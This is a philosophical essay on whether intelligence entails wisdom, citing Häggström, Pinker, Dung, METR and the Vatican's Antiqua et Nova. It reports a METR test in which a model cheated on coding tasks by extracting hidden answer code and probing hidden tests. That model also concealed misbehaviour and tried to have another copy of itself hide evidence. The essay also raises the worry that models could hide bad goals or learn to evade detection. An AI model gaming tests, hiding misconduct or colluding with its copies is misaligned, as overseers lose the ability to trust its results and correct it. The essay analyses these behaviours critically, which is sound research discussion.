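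### What moral realism leaves open

Moral realism is the view that some moral claims are true whatever anyone's goals are. Häggström says it would save humanity from the paperclip maximizer only if any sufficiently intelligent agent could learn the moral truth and learning it compelled the agent to act on it. He calls the combination of moral realism and these two conditions the Moral Realism Tall Order.

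He admits that most of his reply fails if the package is true. He had argued that a machine that dropped paperclips for a worthier goal could never have had paperclips as its final goal. That argument assumes machines can have stable final goals of this kind, which the Tall Order denies, and he concedes "a bit of circularity" in the argument.

Every part of the package is controversial. Parfit's man who doesn't care about Tuesdays gives some support to the idea that an end can be mistaken, but none to the idea that knowing this compels anyone. The manager who thinks it wrong to ship land mines but ships them for the money is evidence against the second idea. Someone who gave moral realism an 80% chance, and each of the two additions an 80% chance if the previous parts were true, would give the whole package about a 51% chance (0.8³). If she otherwise put the risk of catastrophe at 10%, and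 thought the package would remove it entirely, she would still face a risk of about 5%.

Defining intelligence to include wisdom might not remove the danger. Häggström cites a passage in which Bostrom supposes that the true morality is to maximize pleasure. A superintelligence that acted on it would convert matter, including human bodies, into whatever arrangement produces the most pleasure per kilogram. Bostrom suggests exempting the Milky Way from this conversion.

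Häggström credits Stuart Armstrong with pointing out that a machine's goals might change over time and settle at one of several stable points. This possibility lies between two extremes, one where the goals could settle anywhere and one where they would always settle at the moral truth. If Armstrong's possibility holds, the machine's designers would have to find out which starting goals lead to a stable point that people could accept.

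### What happens when people withhold the word?

The argument that wisdom makes a definition of intelligence safe usually runs something like this:

> A truly intelligent system would question an absurd goal. This system never does. So it is not truly intelligent, and we have nothing to fear from it.

If "intelligent" means skilled at choosing means, the opening premise is the claim in dispute, that enough skill brings good judgement with it. If the word also covers good judgement about ends, the premise is true by definition and the system is not intelligent. But the last step is about what the system could do to people, which depends on its skill, and nobody has examined that. The speaker has redefined a term of praise, as Stevenson described, and then assumed that a system that no longer qualifies for the term is less powerful.

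Defining intelligence to include wisdom would not change what the freight office's program does. If the city council let companies advertise a system as intelligent only if it assesses the ends it serves, the owner would have to change his brochure, but the land mines would still arrive on the same day.

People who fear AI can make their argument without the word "intelligence". *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) states the orthogonality thesis in terms of skill at means-ends reasoning, so redefining intelligence to include wisdom doesn't affect it. But the thesis doesn't show that a system with this skill would be dangerous. To argue that, many writers add the claim that agents with almost any goal would seek power, and the same paper reports that nobody yet has a satisfactory general formalization of this claim.

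Neither a narrow definition of intelligence nor a wide one can settle the matter. *Architectural Wisdom* (2026) proposes that intelligence accepts a goal and optimizes for it, while wisdom questions the goal. It supports this separation by arguing that if intelligence implied wisdom, the orthogonality thesis would be false. But anyone who thinks intelligence does imply wisdom will answer that the thesis is false.

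### The empirical bridge

The normative claim could bear on risk if high competence in open-ended tasks, such as running a company or planning a campaign, requires good judgement of ends. A machine without this judgement would then lack the competence to do much harm, and a machine competent enough to do it would probably not have harmful goals. This premise about competence would be an *empirical bridge* between a claim about what reason is and a claim about what machines can do.

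In an interview excerpted in ArtsJournal's *Afraid The Robots Will Take Over?*, the psychologist Steven Pinker says that a system which pursued paperclips and was oblivious to every other goal would be "artificially stupid". This can sound as if he is only refusing to call the system intelligent. Yet in a passage quoted in Edge's *Fear our new robot overlords* (2016), he defines intelligence as the ability to find novel means to a goal and calls the goals "extraneous to the intelligence itself". By that definition, a system that pursued only paperclips could still be highly intelligent.

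On a more generous reading, the two remarks are consistent. The owners of a paperclip factory want paperclips, but they also want to keep their workers alive, pass inspections and make a profit. A system that didn't account for these other aims would be bad at the job they gave it. Pinker adds that no technologically sophisticated society would invent such a system and put it in charge.

The generous reading shows that the system would fail its owners, but it could still achieve whatever goal it actually had, which is the goal that matters to anyone in its way. Pinker's remark about sophisticated societies is a prediction about institutions, and Robodebt makes it hard to share his confidence. In Edge's *What Do You Think About Machines That Think?* (2015), he also expected that slow progress would leave plenty of time to correct mistakes, but progress since then has been faster than he expected.

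The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell made a case for the bridge that depends less on what a society would allow. She suggested in The Salt Lake Tribune (2019) that emotions and "irrational" biases may be what make people generally intelligent instead of narrow savants. She said she could not prove it but believed that nobody could separate general intelligence from these traits, in people or in machines that operate among people.

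*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) offers a possible reason. Perception, learning and reasoning evolved in creatures that had to survive, so what an organism learns depends on what it needs. Intelligence of this kind has values built in from the start, and a mind that could take any goal is unrealistic.

This may well be right about organisms, but an intelligence can be full of values that aren't good. A wolf's intelligence is full of a wolf's values, and by the same reasoning, a machine developed under pressure to pass tests would have an intelligence shaped around passing tests. The argument makes it less likely that a machine's goals would be random, but it doesn't make them likely to be kind.

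Language models, which learn from vast amounts of human writing, provide more direct support. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) points out that they consistently understand morality well, which makes them much less prone to exploit a badly worded instruction. A very capable system might never take "make paperclips" literally. The paper also grants that goals may generalize wrongly to some degree in new environments, and that bad goals may be hard to detect, since a system that had them would benefit from hiding them.

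Dung (2024), in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, rejects the claim that a superintelligence must be moral, but takes seriously the thought behind it, that smarter people usually learn and reason better, presumably about morality too. Dung cites the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's observation that very few of the twentieth century's great scientists and intellectuals supported the Nazis, although Werner Heisenberg is perhaps an exception.

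This is rather weak evidence about intelligence. The Nazis drove many of those scientists out for being Jewish, so their opposition did not require unusual moral insight. The men who ran the Reich Security Main Office were far from Einstein's level, but they were well above average at the kind of thinking that universities reward, and this did not prevent them from reaching the conclusions they did.

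"Good judgement of ends" could mean knowing what other people want, being able to tell better ends from worse ones, or acting on the better ones. A machine that runs a company surely has to know what its customers and regulators want, and the record of language models suggests that a machine can also learn to say which ends are better. But a machine could have both abilities and still be dangerous, just as a confidence trickster has to know what his victims want and may know that defrauding them is wrong. The danger disappears only if the machine acts on the better ends, and the case that a capable machine would do so is weaker than the case for the other two abilities.

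Dung argues that people who claim that intelligence and moral reasoning depend on each other misunderstand what it means for intelligence and goals to be independent. Häggström's distinction shows one way they could be independent, since a machine might follow every step of a moral argument and still not be motivated by it. Dung thinks current AI research gives further reasons to expect that a superintelligence could have bad goals.

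None of this disproves the bridge. No experiment has yet answered Müller and Cannon's question about where a widening view would stop, and machines that manage whole projects for years may need something like a conscience to stay on course. Finding out is difficult in practice because, as *Architectural Wisdom* points out, wisdom lacks the benchmarks that intelligence has, and the evidence for it comes, at best, from individual cases.

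### How a score depends on what counts as success

A June 2026 test of an OpenAI model shows how awkward it can be to measure skill without deciding what the skill is for. METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI systems, tried to measure the *50% time horizon* of GPT-5.6 Sol. This is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a person, that a model completes in half of its attempts. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, METR gave the model more than 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a day.

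The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same setup. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that spelled out the expected answer. In others, it built exploits into its intermediate submissions to find out what the hidden tests would check.

| How METR counts cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
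|---|---|---|
| As failure, its usual method | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Not at all, leaving those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | over 270 hours | none given |

How cheating is counted can change whether a task length falls within a model's horizon. Suppose a model attempts ten tasks that would each take a person sixteen hours. It solves four as intended, cheats on four and fails two. Counting cheating as failure gives a success rate of 40%, which puts sixteen hours beyond the model's horizon. Excluding the cheating attempts gives four out of six, or 67%, and counting them as successes gives 80%. Either of these rates puts sixteen hours well within its horizon.

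METR does not regard any of its figures as robust. Excluding the cheating attempts, for example, left it without data for several of the most informative long tasks. METR believed the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art because of other benchmark scores and the long-term trend. METR worked under a confidentiality agreement that let OpenAI review the report, but says the review did not change its conclusions.

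METR measured skill at software and took no position on whether intelligence includes wisdom, but its scoring raises the same issue on a small scale. The usual method gives credit only for solving a task within the limits its authors expected, so the score partly reflects respect for the task's purpose. A tester who accepts any answer that passes measures something closer to skill with means alone.

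The lower figure is the better guide for an employer who wants the work done properly. But the model that scores 11.3 hours also found the hidden answers, and denying it credit for that doesn't make it less able to do so again. The highest figure doesn't measure its true power either, because copying an answer doesn't show that it could have done the work.

The episode counts somewhat against the bridge, because the system can do long software tasks yet often disregards what they are for. METR also reports that it concealed misbehaviour, and that incidents OpenAI shared included attempts to tell another copy of the model to hide evidence. But METR thinks the prompts and the wording of tasks can affect how often a model cheats, and a coding task with a hidden test is closer to an exam than to running a company. Someone who believes in the bridge can say that it holds only at a higher level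 of competence, in messier work. She would then have to say roughly where that level begins, because otherwise no result could count against her view.

Good behaviour would also be hard to interpret, because a wise model and one that had learned to hide its misbehaviour could produce the same test results. METR is somewhat reassured that the misbehaviour was overt and that OpenAI caught it. It says it could become more concerned if future models misbehave much less, because they might have learned to avoid detection.

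### The Vatican's two claims

*Antiqua et Nova* (2025), a note from two Vatican departments, warns about the power behind AI and also denies that AI is intelligent in the full sense. It is therefore a useful test of whether someone can hold both claims at once.

The note grants AI sophisticated abilities to perform tasks, "but not the ability to think", because it uses an old and broad idea of intelligence. Following Thomas Aquinas, it treats step-by-step reasoning and the direct grasp of truth as two ways one intelligence works. It says human intelligence involves the whole person, including the body, relationships with others and an openness to what is true and good. When engineers call a machine intelligent, they mean only that it produces suitable responses.

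The note's warning covers both institutions and machines. A few powerful companies control the main applications of AI. The note also warns against what Pope Francis called the technocratic paradigm, in which people expect technology alone to solve every problem and often set aside human dignity for efficiency. It says that human control may diminish as systems get better at learning independently, and that what some researchers call existential risk "demands serious attention".

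These claims are consistent because the note has separate words for the skill and for the fuller capacity. It says that AI often rivals or surpasses people in speed and skill, and it never argues that a machine is harmless because it cannot think. It uses the normative claim to support the warning when it says that autonomous weapons are a grave concern because they lack the human capacity for moral judgement. A person therefore has to make those judgements, and the note insists that someone must remain responsible for every decision made with AI.

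The Church has since returned to the subject in a more authoritative document, the *Encyclical Letter “Magnifica Humanitas” of Pope Leo XIV* (2026), which is about safeguarding the human person in the age of AI. Leo XIV signed it on the 135th anniversary of *Rerum Novarum*, Leo XIII's encyclical on the condition of industrial workers. The date suggests that Leo XIV sees AI partly as a question of how powerful institutions treat people.

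*Antiqua et Nova* is less consistent about how strong its denial is. It says that a machine's computational abilities are "only a fraction" of what the human mind can do, which is the mildest form of the normative claim. But it also says that the machine does not think at all, which is close to the strongest. It says that AI cannot "currently" replicate moral discernment, which suggests that a later model might. Elsewhere it ties conscience to being a human person, which would rule this out for any model.

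The note is less convincing when it treats AI as a tool. It says that AI systems ultimately pursue goals that humans have assigned to them, and that AI, like any tool, extends human power. It ranks deliberate misuse as a more pressing concern than the theoretical risks, mainly because people have deliberately committed so many atrocities. That is a sensible reason to worry about misuse, but a system that lacks thought, in the note's sense, can still fail to do what its users want. METR found this when it gave a model programming tasks and the model went looking for the answers.
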